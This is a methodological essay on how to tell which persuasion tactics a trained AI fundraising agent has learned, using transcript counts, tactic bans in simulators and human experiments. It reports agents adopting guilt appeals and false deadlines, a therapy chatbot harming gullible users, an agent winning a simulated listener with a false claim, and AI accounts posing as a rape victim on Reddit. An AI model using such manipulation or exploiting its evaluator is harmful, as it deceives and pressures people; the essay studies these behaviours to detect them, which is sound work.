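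Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked when guilt first appeared in each conversation. When it appeared early, 45.9% of people donated, compared with 34.3% when it appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it appeared late. Persuaders may have tried guilt as a last resort when they were about to fail, and they had no reason to use it on people who agreed early. Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt. People also donated less often after early guilt than in conversations without guilt, but with 37 early-guilt conversations, that 10-point gap could easily be chance.

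Some tactics may look effective because persuaders use them on people who are already inclined to donate. Conversations in which the persuader appealed to the donor's earlier commitments ended in a donation 63.5% of the time, against 51.2% for the rest, but such an appeal is easier to make when the donor has half agreed. The gap was larger for reciprocity, which includes offers to match a gift, at 72.2% against 52.2%. Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which reads like a reply to someone who has just offered to donate.

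In the original analysis of PersuasionForGood, only one of the ten tactics, donation information, was significantly associated with giving. According to Wang and colleagues, persuaders mostly used it late in the conversation. In their sample dialogue, after the donor says "That sounds great" and asks about the money, the persuader explains that it comes out of the task payment. People who have decided to give need to know how, so the decision may well have prompted the persuader to provide the information.

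Researchers often try to remove this problem by adjusting for the donor's mood. When Petrova and colleagues adjusted for the donor's average sentiment and interest, the odds of a donation in conversations with guilt were 0.60 times those in conversations without it. The ratio calculated from the unadjusted donation rates is 0.38, so much of the gap was associated with the donor's attitude. But the averages include replies that came after the guilt appeal. If guilt annoyed donors, adjusting for their mood removes part of its real effect. If donors hid their reluctance behind polite replies, some of the reverse causation remains.

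Adjusting only for what the donor wrote before the appeal would be better. The tactics in a persuader's opening message need the least adjustment, because Wang and colleagues chose the persuaders at random, so their tactics are independent of the donor's characteristics until the donor first replies. But a persuader who opens with guilt may also differ from others in tone or effort, so the comparison would show the effect of meeting such a persuader, which may include more than the effect of guilt.

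Using a trained agent doesn't make labelled transcripts easier to interpret. The better the agent has learned to match tactics to donors, the more closely its tactics follow the donor's state of mind, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. The same objection applies to the correlations between manipulative cues and outcomes that Akbulut and colleagues report, and reviewers raised it about a study in which chatbots tried to persuade voters. Randomly assigning the tactic avoids the problem.

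Labelling errors affect a simple count of how often an agent uses a tactic, but reverse causation doesn't. Suppose guilt was absent before training and appears in 10% of conversations afterwards. A coder who catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would report a rise from 5% to 12.5%. This 7.5-point rise is smaller than the true 10-point rise but in the right direction, provided that the coder's error rates are the same on both sets of transcripts. If training also made the agent wordier or more emotional, the coder may wrongly flag more conversations after training, and part of the reported rise would not be real.

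## Which tactics did the training produce, and which only suit the simulator?

A trained agent usually starts as a language model that can already persuade, so its transcripts mix old tactics with ones it learned in training. Some of the learned tactics may work only on the simulated user. The invented charity can start sorting the tactics before it recruits participants. It counts how often the agent uses each tactic before and after training, bans each tactic in the simulation to see how much reward the agent loses, and repeats the bans with a different simulated donor.

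### Counting tactics before and after training

Suppose the coders find guilt in 5% of the untrained agent's turns and 20% of the trained agent's. The odds of a tactic are the share of turns that contain it divided by the share that don't, so the odds of guilt rise from 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 to 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.0526 = 4.75. A rise from 50% to 65% is also 15 percentage points, but its odds ratio is only 1.86, because the agent already used the tactic in half its turns.

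Researchers usually take the logarithm:

log odds ratio = ln(0.25) − ln(0.0526) = 1.56

A tactic that fell from 20% to 5% would score −1.56, and the reverse change would score +1.56. The falls matter too, because training on simulated donors may remove a tactic that works on people.

With 1,000 turns from each version, the standard error of the log odds ratio is

√(1/50 + 1/950 + 1/200 + 1/800) = 0.165

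The four denominators are the numbers of turns with and without guilt, first before training and then after. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.4 to 6.6. The true uncertainty is larger, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other. The charity can allow for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single turns.

The false deadline appeared in no turns before training and in 10% of turns afterwards, which makes the odds ratio infinite. Adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, a common remedy, gives an odds ratio of about 220, with an interval from 14 to 3,600. The tactic is clearly new, but the interval is too wide for 220 to be a useful estimate of how much training increased it.

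Both versions of the agent should also face the same situations. If the trained agent annoys donors, more of them will hesitate, and it will use guilt more often even if it responds to hesitation as it did before. To rule this out, the charity can give both versions the same unfinished conversations and compare their next messages.

An overall count can also hide a tactic that the agent uses on only a few people. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice mainly to the 2% of simulated users who were gullible, so an average over all users would make the behaviour look rare. They found it because they had deliberately included the gullible users and could look at those conversations separately.

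*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model's tactics before and after training. The model had to persuade a simulated listener to agree to things such as a medical protocol or a financial decision. In 120 new scenarios, training raised the rate of full agreement from 5.0% to 52.5%. The study tracked five tactics turn by turn: open questions about the listener's concerns, evidence, concrete plans, requests for a commitment, and reminders that the choice is the listener's own. The trained agent asked an open question in about 80% of its first turns, then moved on to plans and requests. The untrained version relied more on reminders about free choice and offered far fewer concrete plans.

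The prompt for every persuader included the advice "Diagnose first", and part of the reward came from a language model that scored the agent on asking open questions before arguing. Liu and colleagues write that the agent learned to ask first and act later without explicit instruction, but it may have learned to follow this advice more closely rather than discovered that asking first works on the listener.

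*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) shows less about what training changed. Cheng and You trained a small model to raise a simulated listener's support for a claim, then had another language model pick the three main tactics in each transcript from a list of eight. Evidence, credibility and the importance of the request were named most often, for both small and large models. But the labelling model had to name three tactics even when a message contained only one, so a tactic can look more common than it is. Cheng and You illustrate the effect of training with example conversations rather than counts.

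### Banning a tactic in the simulation

A tactic can become more common during training without increasing the reward. It may just have appeared in the same messages as a tactic that did, as when the Diplomacy agent began duplicating its private diary entries. To test whether guilt increases donations, the charity runs the trained agent again on the same simulated donors but doesn't let it use guilt. If the average gift drops from $0.90 to $0.85, guilt added about $0.05 per conversation for this agent.

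Because the charity applies the ban to every conversation, with hesitant and willing donors alike, the result doesn't suffer from the reverse causation that makes labelled transcripts misleading. This is an experiment, but on simulated donors. If gifts vary with a standard deviation of $0.75, as they did among the people who talked to Hong and colleagues' agent, detecting a loss of $0.05 takes about 3,500 conversations with each version. That many conversations are easy to run in a simulation but expensive with people.

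The agent that Zeng and colleagues trained scores each of its 27 tactics at every turn and uses the one with the highest score, so it would be easy to remove one tactic and have the agent use the next best. Zeng and colleagues did not try this, and they don't report which tactics their agent came to favour. The agent is also unlikely to have invented new wording, because its software looks for a suitable reply in the PersuasionForGood conversations and generates a new one only if it finds no close match. Any simulator artefacts would therefore lie mostly in which tactics the agent chooses and when.

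An agent that writes freely needs a screener to enforce a ban on guilt appeals. The screener, in practice a language model, reads each draft and sends it back if it contains one. If it catches only 80% of guilt appeals, the test will underestimate their effect, because the rest still reach people. Rewriting may also make messages worse in general. The charity can measure this by sending back the same number of drafts chosen at random.

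The loss also depends on what the agent does instead. If guilt and the false deadline both work on hesitant simulated donors, the agent may lose little when the charity bans either one but a lot when it bans both. Banning a tactic in the finished agent also differs from training a new agent without it, because the new agent can learn a substitute during training, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did when they filtered its training data.

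None of these studies banned a tactic, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest why it is worth doing. Part of their agent's reward depended on the simulated listener's state of mind. After each reply, the software prompted a copy of the listener with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. It subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and the agent earned a reward when the result went up.

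They coded 5,108 messages for 13 tactics and measured how each tactic related to this turn-by-turn reward and to final agreement. The two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. Spelling out who would do what by when was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of agreement but ranked last for the turn-by-turn reward. Open questions ranked first for that reward and had no significant association with agreement. When the researchers doubled the weight of that reward, listeners were just as open to the proposal at the end, but only 30.0% agreed in full.

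An agent can therefore learn a tactic because it raises one part of the reward, even if the tactic does little to persuade anyone. The link between detailed plans and agreement is harder to interpret, because an agent has more reason to discuss logistics with a listener who is about to agree. Banning agents from offering detailed plans would show how much of the link is causal.

### Changing the simulated user

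Banning a tactic shows how much it helps with the simulated donor the agent trained on. To see whether the tactic depends on that donor's quirks, the charity repeats the ban with a different simulated donor, preferably one from another developer or one fitted to records of real conversations, because similar language models may share quirks.

Cheng and You tested their whole agent this way. They trained it on one listener, Llama-3.1-8B, and then tried it on two others. The table shows the average change in support, on a seven-point scale, after three rounds of argument. They used two training methods, and the table gives results for the one that did better with Mistral. The two methods did about equally well with the other listeners.

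| Simulated listener | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

They reasonably conclude that the agent had not simply learned to exploit one listener. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. The gain from training was only about a third as large on Qwen as on Llama, and the untrained agent moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama.

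One of their examples looks like a simulator artefact. The simulated listener starts out neutral on the claim that ice melts when heated, as few people would. It stays neutral after the untrained agent's short explanation. The trained agent sends a long technical explanation, which wrongly states that the melting point rises as the ice warms, and the listener gives this explanation as the reason for its growing support.

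A developer can also build simulated listeners that differ in known ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, where the agent plays the prosecutor and the simulated listener is the court. Each court follows a formula for changing its mind. One of the formulas, Grether's model, can be written as

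odds of guilt afterwards = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds of guilt before)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. When α and β are both 1, the court follows Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating. If it starts at even odds and hears testimony that is four times more likely if the defendant is guilty, it becomes 80% sure of guilt. With β = 0.5, the court underreacts to evidence and becomes 67% sure.

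Prosecutors trained on a mixture of courts changed beliefs by 2.5–12% more than prosecutors trained only on Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which neither group had trained with. Based on case studies, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the mixture taught the agents to stress causal links, answer objections in advance and use weak evidence more carefully, but they did not count how often the agents used these tactics. The charity could similarly test a ban on the false deadline with simulated donors that overreact to new information and with ones that underreact. If the ban lowers the agent's reward only with donors that overreact, the charity learns which people the deadline might affect.

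Liu and colleagues' agent also persuaded listeners it had not trained with. On 60 scenarios, it won full agreement from 52% of listeners when Qwen3-14B, the model it had trained with, played them, 75% when GPT-5.6 Luna did and 45% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, more than any of the untrained models they compared it with. With listeners torn between two motives, it succeeded only 12.5% of the time when Qwen played them, but 62.5% with Luna and 50% with Haiku. Qwen seems to have played undecided people in a way that made them unusually hard to persuade.

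### Ranking the three tactics

The table gives invented results for the charity's three tactics. On its original simulated donors, the trained agent raises $0.90 per conversation.

| Tactic | Share of turns, before and after training | Odds ratio | Loss when banned, original simulator | Loss when banned, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching offer | 10% → 30% | 3.9 | $0.12 | $0.11 |
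| Guilt | 5% → 20% | 4.75 | $0.05 | $0.04 |
| False deadline | 0% → 10% | about 220 | $0.10 | $0.00 |

The agent used the false deadline most often and the matching offer least often, but banning the matching offer had the largest effect. Guilt has less than half the effect of the matching offer, but it still works on the second simulator. The false deadline has almost as much effect as the matching offer on the original simulated donors and none on the new ones, as we would expect of a simulator artefact. If the charity could test only two tactics on people, it would choose the matching offer and guilt, assuming that tactics rank in roughly the same order for simulated donors as for people.

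### Do simulated participants rank tactics as people do?

Liu and colleagues, Cheng and You, and Cheng and colleagues tested their trained agents only on simulated listeners, as did Zeng and colleagues and Williams and colleagues. The 45 people in Cheng and You's study read conversations with a persuader other than the trained agent and mostly judged the simulated listener's reactions reasonable. The people in Cheng and colleagues' study checked labels for the strength of the evidence.

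Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how training affects a model's ability to persuade people, though without simulated listeners or a list of tactics. In their study, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments made a model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than it was at the previous stage. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed more minds, added only 0.03. A charity that compared transcripts from before and after a stage like that might find new habits, but they would have little effect on how well the model persuades people.

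The most direct comparison of tactics comes from Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*. They tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour through a fixed text, a standard chatbot or a chatbot that asked about the person first. Each of these used one of four approaches:

- asking people to imagine their future selves;
- appealing to moral values;
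- suggesting concrete actions;
- "freestyle", in which the language model chose its own approach.

About 1,200 American adults took part, each randomly assigned to one of the twelve combinations. A language model also played two groups of the same size, one with the traits of the real participants and the other with invented profiles.

The simulated participants changed far more than the people did. On a measure of sustainable consumption, rescaled to 0–100, scores rose by 1.7 points for people, 13.9 for simulated copies of real participants and 24.6 for invented participants. Both simulated groups' reports of how much single-use plastic they already used also shifted by roughly 17 to 21 points, although a short conversation can't change past behaviour. People's answers to that question hardly changed.

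A simulator that inflated every effect tenfold would still rank the tactics correctly, so Doudkin and colleagues also correlated the average changes for the four approaches in people with those in the simulated participants. For reported behaviour, the correlation was −0.97, meaning the simulation ranked the approaches in nearly the reverse of the human order. The paper doesn't identify the approaches that changed places. The correlations for support for climate policy and belief in climate change after the conversation were also strongly negative (−0.91 and −0.89), but neither was statistically significant.

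This is weak evidence that simulations get the order backwards. The researchers calculated many correlations, each from only four points. People's reported behaviour barely changed, so the order of the approaches among people on that outcome may be mostly noise. The study also had no condition without persuasion, so it compares the approaches only with freestyle.

When the researchers analysed the people alone, hardly any approach differed from the others. Imagining one's future self raised environmental intentions slightly, but only with the personalised chatbot (p = 0.04). Chance could easily produce such a result across nine outcomes with several comparisons on each. The result does agree with the analysis of all three groups together, in which imagining one's future self was the only approach that beat freestyle on intentions.

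### Testing tactics that look like artefacts

The false deadline may still be worth testing on people, even though it earned nothing on the second simulator. The charity's two simulators disagree, and it doesn't know which is closer to people. The second may respond unusually little to deadlines, much as Qwen was unusually hard to persuade when it played an undecided listener.

Simulators can also agree with each other and be wrong about people. Emotional appeals sway language models less than they sway people, so guilt could fail on every simulator the charity tries and still raise donations from people. An average can also hide an effect on a small group. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, banning the harmful advice would have reduced the chatbot's reward only slightly, because so few of its users were gullible, but the harm to those users would have been serious. Wrongly dismissing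 a tactic that could do harm is a worse mistake than testing it unnecessarily.

Screening tactics in simulation can also keep some from ever being tested on people. Doudkin and colleagues chose their four approaches from seven after 15,000 simulated interactions. They dropped appeals to social norms and to scientific information, among others, because these did less well in the simulation. The four they kept had so little effect on people that we can't assume the rejected ones would have done worse. The charity could avoid this problem by also testing the false deadline, or another tactic that failed in simulation, on people. If that tactic fails with people too, the charity has some reason to trust its second simulator to screen the next agent.

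## How is a named tactic turned into a treatment for participants?

After the simulations, the invented charity wants to test guilt, the matching offer and the false deadline on people. Someone first has to put each tactic into words, and the wording always adds something besides the tactic. For example, "If you keep the whole sum, a child will miss supper tonight" is a guilt appeal, but it also tells the donor what the money buys and makes the request longer.

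### Three ways to deliver a tactic

The simplest method is to write one message that uses guilt and one that doesn't, and give each participant one of them. Experiments on companion apps, for example, delivered tactics as single messages. With this method the charity knows exactly what everyone read, but two separately written messages differ in many ways, and the guilt message may be better written.

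A stricter method starts from one request, which the charity can take from the agent's own transcripts, and adds or removes a single sentence. Both groups then read the same words except for that sentence, so any difference in donations must come from it, though not necessarily from its appeal to guilt.

In the third method, participants have a live conversation with a language model instructed to use one tactic. The model can answer objections and choose when to use the tactic, as the trained agent does. The instructions are the same for every participant, but the conversations differ, and the model may not follow the instructions.

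| Delivery | What stays the same | What can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed messages | Every word within a group | The messages differ in more than the tactic |
| One message with a sentence added or removed | Every word except that sentence | The sentence brings length, facts or implications with it |
| Language model in live conversation | The instructions | Wording, length, facts, and whether the tactic appears at all |

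### Matched controls

If the guilt sentence raises donations, the cause may be the fact about supper. The charity can check by giving a third group another twelve-word sentence that states the same fact without the blame: "If you give the whole sum, a child will have supper tonight." If people give $0.50 after the bare request, $0.58 after the supper sentence and $0.60 after the guilt sentence, most of the gain comes from telling them what their money buys.

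The charity needs both comparisons. Comparing with the bare request shows what the agent gains by adding its sentence, and comparing with the matched sentence shows how much of that gain comes from guilt.

### What participants infer

A sentence can also change people's beliefs about things it doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a text information equivalent if they leave participants with the same beliefs about everything except the feature the experimenter meant to vary.

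Researchers gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support attacking it. A computer decided at random whether the story called the country a democracy. They also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and oil reserves. These questions are placebo tests, because both groups should give the same answers if the texts are information equivalent. With the basic story, the groups differed on every question. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country with closer ties to the United States, and any of these beliefs could have made them less willing to attack.

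Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or oil. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. A gunman shot the president, and the army seized power only if he died. This gave readers less reason to link democracy with the country's other features. In all three versions of the story, people were less willing to attack a democracy, so the mistaken inferences did not change the conclusion.

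A donor who reads that a sponsor will double every gift may also infer that the sponsor has checked the charity, or that the charity already has plenty of money. If the charity only wants to know what effect the agent's sentence has, these inferences are part of that effect, because donors who talk to the agent make them as well. They are a problem if the charity wants to claim that doubling itself works and apply the finding to other wordings.

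It could then tell all participants that a sponsor is doubling half of the gifts, chosen by lot, and tell each person whether their gift was chosen. Stating the odds matters. When Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery for childcare places in another story, some differences remained, perhaps because people who had won assumed there were many places.

### Using a language model as the persuader

In an experiment with live conversations, a language model can do the work of a trained actor. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 in this way in two experiments with Americans. One was about immigration (1,862 people) and the other about how far schools should keep teachers' social and political views out of the classroom (1,819 people). Participants answered three questions about the topic, and GPT-4 then argued against the position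 they held. A computer assigned each person to one of six conditions:

- a generic persuasive message;
- a message that GPT-4 tailored to the person's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people persuade themselves and offered no new arguments;
- a message about board games (control);
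- a six-turn conversation about board games (control).

The treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than the controls, except that the motivational interview had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The researchers had expected the tailored message to persuade people more than the generic one, and conversation to persuade them more than either. They found no clear differences between the four treatments, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points.

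Argyle and colleagues also checked what GPT-4 had written. When they plotted embeddings of each participant's text, texts from the same condition clustered together. They then had another model, GPT-4o, reduce each text to one sentence stating its main argument. In a plot of these summaries, the conditions overlapped. GPT-4 therefore seems to have made similar arguments in different styles, as the researchers intended. But a one-sentence summary doesn't preserve a text's length or most of its facts, so the check could miss differences in either.

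In the direct conversation, GPT-4 received the person's background, as it did for the tailored message, and a list of persuasive tactics to use. Comparing that conversation with the generic message therefore changes the format, the background information and the tactics all at once.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) came closer to testing single tactics. GPT-3.5 tried to convince people that buying and selling kidneys should be legal, with instructions to use utilitarian arguments (about overall welfare), deontological arguments (about rights and duties), emotion or stories. In the sample replies, the utilitarian chatbot strayed from its instructions by appealing to people's autonomy over their bodies, and the deontological chatbot did so by arguing that a legal market would save lives. This overlap may be one reason why the two kinds of argument did not differ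 significantly in how far they moved opinions. The replies also varied in length. The first story ran to about 125 words despite a limit of 100, while the first utilitarian reply had 67.

### Checking what the model delivered

To check which tactics the model used, researchers can have participants' conversations coded by people who don't know which instructions it received. Akbulut and colleagues coded conversations about public policy and found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal to pursue.

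If cues appeared independently in each reply at these rates, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with the instructions and 37% of the time without them. The groups would differ by only 47 percentage points, so comparing them would show about half of the effect of receiving a cue.

The charity can correct for this by dividing. If its own model had the same rates and the group with the instructions gave $0.05 more, the estimated effect of receiving a cue would be 0.05/0.47, or about $0.11. This assumes that the instructions change donations only through the cues. If they also make the model's messages ruder or wordier, the estimate includes the effects of those changes.

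The charity should compare the groups as the computer assigned them. Comparing conversations that contained guilt with those that didn't would bring back the reverse causation that makes transcripts misleading. The charity should use the codes only to judge how well the assignment controlled whether guilt appeared.

Coders can confirm that the guilt sentence was there, but not that participants noticed it. After participants had given their final opinion, Sheen asked them to rate statements such as whether the AI had used emotion or told a story. The order matters because asking about guilt before the donation would draw attention to the guilt. The charity's analysis should still include people who noticed nothing.

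Participants might also work out the purpose of the study and give the answer they think the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by telling some participants what the experimenters expected. Across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 people, this did not change the treatment effects. That is reassuring for fixed messages in online surveys, though people may behave differently in a conversation with a persuader.

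### Several messages for each tactic

An experiment with one guilt message measures only that message's effect. Another guilt message might do better or worse, and recruiting more people won't show by how much. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new text for each participant in the persuasive conditions. They describe this as best practice because the result then doesn't depend on one message's wording.

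We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose the charity uses m guilt messages, whose true effects on donations vary with a standard deviation of s. Individual donations vary with a standard deviation of d, and each group has n people. The standard error of the average effect of guilt is then

√(s²/m + 2d²/n)

If s = $0.10 and d = $0.75, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about $0.105 with one message and $0.040 with 20. Recruiting 10,000 people per group would reduce the one-message error only to $0.101.

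The formula treats the messages as a random sample of guilt appeals, so the charity has to decide which guilt appeals it wants to learn about. To learn about its own agent's appeals, it should draw guilt sentences at random from the agent's transcripts instead of choosing the strongest ones. Twenty versions that a language model writes from one prompt may be near copies of each other, and the standard error would then be too small for conclusions about guilt appeals in general.

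### Adjusting for what else a message contains

With many varied messages, the charity can't write a matched control for each. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe a statistical remedy. They warn that having a language model write the messages does not solve the problem by itself, because a model asked for one idea tends to bring in others that usually go with it. Their method works as follows:

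1. A computer randomly chooses the prompt for each participant, for example to write a request with or without guilt.
2. A person or a program codes each message for guilt, in case the model ignored its prompt.
3. Each participant reads one message and responds.
4. The researcher saves the model's internal representation of the message, which is the list of numbers from which the model produced the text. With Llama 3, the model they used, they kept 4,096 numbers per message.
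5. A neural network condenses the list into a summary of whatever else in the message helps to predict the response. The researcher then compares messages that have similar summaries but differ in guilt.

The researcher can't adjust for the full list because the list determines the text, so two messages with the same list can't differ in whether they contain guilt.

To make the comparison, the method gives each participant a score:

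μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π)

Y is the participant's donation, and T is 1 if the message contained guilt and 0 if not. μ₁ and μ₀ are the donations that the network predicts for a message with this summary, with and without guilt. π is the probability that such a message contains guilt. The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the prediction error. If the network predicts $0.60 with guilt and $0.50 without, π is 0.5, and a participant who read a message with guilt donates $0.80, the score is 0.10 + 0.20/0.5 = $0.50. The estimated effect of guilt is the average score over all participants.

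Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an experiment by Fong and Grimmer in which people read politicians' Wikipedia biographies and rated the politicians from 0 to 100. They had Llama 3 repeat each biography to obtain a representation of the text. Signs of a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two rival methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7, and the second is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. Imai and Nakamura's coding of military background was crude, though, because it counted any biography containing "military", "army" or "veteran", which would include a veteran legislator who never served.

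The method assumes separability, meaning that the tactic could be present or absent while everything else in the message stayed the same. In simulations where the tactic and the other content overlapped heavily, every method failed, including this one. If all the charity's guilt messages mention a hungry child and no others do, no adjustment can separate the effect of guilt from the effect of mentioning the child. A π close to 0 or 1 is one warning sign. A better test is to edit only the tactic, collect new responses and see whether the estimate holds, which means running the edited-message experiment after all.

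The model must also write the same text each time it gets the same prompt, and Imai and Nakamura advise against models with memory, so the method suits single messages better than live conversations. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) cites an extension by Nakamura and Imai to sequences of features and their positions. This extension might help compare an appeal to guilt early in a conversation with one made later.

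### What researchers may do to participants

People who know that a sentence is there to make them feel guilty may react differently to it, so researchers often reveal the purpose only afterwards. In return, they limit the harm a tactic can do. Akbulut and colleagues invented the non-profits, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments, and participants could give up only small bonuses, such as $3 in the American policy study. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants were debriefed about the deception and took a quiz on it. The researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they accept that avoiding it makes their setting less realistic. A tactic that persuades people to give up $3 might fail, or work differently, when their savings are at stake.

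The topic can also limit the harm. Sheen chose kidney markets partly because most economists favour them, and considered it ethically preferable to move people towards expert opinion.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people without their consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), describes three kinds of comment, assigned to posts at random. The first was generic. The second used the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The AI comments won deltas 9% to 18% of the time, compared with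 3% for human comments.

Forum users did not know they were in an experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), moderators found that the experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. By the moderators' account, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

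According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. However, in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson says that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed for the magazine Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that researchers must inform participants even about low risks.

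The experiment randomised the kind of comment but not the false identity, so it could not test whether an invented rape survivor changed more minds than the same argument without one. The researchers also dropped posts that had since disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If some people deleted their posts because of the comments, the remaining sample is biased.

Some tactics can't acceptably be used on participants in any form. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged the harmful impulses of gullible users, and if a participant relapsed, a debriefing couldn't reliably undo it. Other tactics may be acceptable in a weaker form. For example, one cue in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues was making people doubt their own perception, but the conversation was short and little was at stake. When even a weaker form is unacceptable, researchers can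 show people a transcript of someone else's conversation, which tests whether they recognise the tactic but not whether it would work on them.

### The false deadline as a treatment

The charity gives each participant a $2 bonus and a private donation page, then randomly assigns one of three requests. The first has no sentence about timing. The second adds "The appeal runs all week", and the third adds "The appeal closes at midnight". The added sentences are the same length and both concern timing, but only the deadline creates pressure. In practice the charity would use several deadline sentences from the agent's transcripts, each paired with its own matched sentence. Afterwards it would ask participants how urgently they think it needs the money, in case the deadline suggested an emergency.

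A review board would probably ask these questions:

- **Does the deadline have to be false?** It doesn't. The charity can close the third group's pages at midnight and leave the others open all week. Readers can't tell a true deadline from a false one, so they should react in the same way. Counting donations over the whole week also shows whether the deadline produced extra gifts or only earlier ones.
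- **What can participants lose?** They can lose only the bonus. The charity should let them take back their gifts after the debriefing.
- **What do they agree to beforehand?** The consent form can say that they will read a request designed to influence them, without naming the tactic.
- **Who should not take part?** Children shouldn't, and nor should people for whom $2 matters a great deal.
- **When do they learn the purpose?** The debriefing has to wait until the week is over, and by then some people will ignore it. The charity could pay them a little to read it.

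The matching offer must also be true, so the charity needs a sponsor who really doubles the gifts. A false deadline matters only if the question is whether donors who find the page still open the next day would stop trusting the charity. The charity could describe such a case to people and ask how they would react, although their answers may differ from what they would do.

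## How does a factorial experiment separate the effects of several tactics?

The invented charity now has a treatment for each of its three tactics. It could run three separate experiments, but that would take three sets of participants and wouldn't show how the tactics work together. A factorial experiment tests all three tactics with one set of participants by switching each tactic on or off independently, so that every combination is tested.

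Three tactics, each either used or not, make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The charity's request has one sentence about what the money buys, one about the sponsor and one about timing. Each sentence has a version that uses the tactic and a neutral version of similar length. A computer randomly assigns 1,600 people to the eight requests, 200 to each, and the charity counts how many give any of their $2 bonus. The table shows invented results for the eight groups.

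| Other tactics in the request | Gave, without guilt | Gave, with guilt | Effect of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Matching offer | 52% | 54% | +2 points |
| Deadline | 41% | 49% | +8 points |
| Matching offer and deadline | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

### Main effects and interactions

Let p be a group's donation rate, with three subscripts that show whether guilt, the matching offer and the deadline were on (1) or off (0). The rate with guilt alone is p₁₀₀, and the rate with no tactics is p₀₀₀.

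The main effect of a tactic is its average effect over all the combinations of the others. Each row of the table has two groups that differ only in guilt, so the main effect of guilt is the average of the last column:

[(p₁₀₀ − p₀₀₀) + (p₁₁₀ − p₀₁₀) + (p₁₀₁ − p₀₀₁) + (p₁₁₁ − p₀₁₁)] / 4 = (10 + 2 + 8 + 0) / 4 = 5 points

Of the 800 people who read the guilt sentence, 52% gave, compared with 47% of the 800 who didn't. The difference is again 5 points. Calculated the same way, the main effect is 9 points for the matching offer and 1 point for the deadline.

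An interaction is the amount by which one tactic's effect changes when another is present. To find the interaction between guilt and the matching offer, the charity subtracts guilt's average effect without the offer from its average effect with it:

[(p₁₁₀ − p₀₁₀) + (p₁₁₁ − p₀₁₁)] / 2 − [(p₁₀₀ − p₀₀₀) + (p₁₀₁ − p₀₀₁)] / 2 = 1 − 9 = −8 points

Guilt adds 9 points to a request without a matching offer but only 1 point to a request with one. Perhaps both tactics persuade the same undecided people, so few are left for guilt to persuade once the sponsor has promised to double gifts. The other two interactions are small, at −2 points for guilt with the deadline and +2 for the matching offer with the deadline.

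### The gain over one group per tactic

A more familiar design has one control group and one group for each tactic. With the same 1,600 people, that makes four groups of 400. If σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect of guilt (the square of its standard error) is

σ²/400 + σ²/400 = σ²/200

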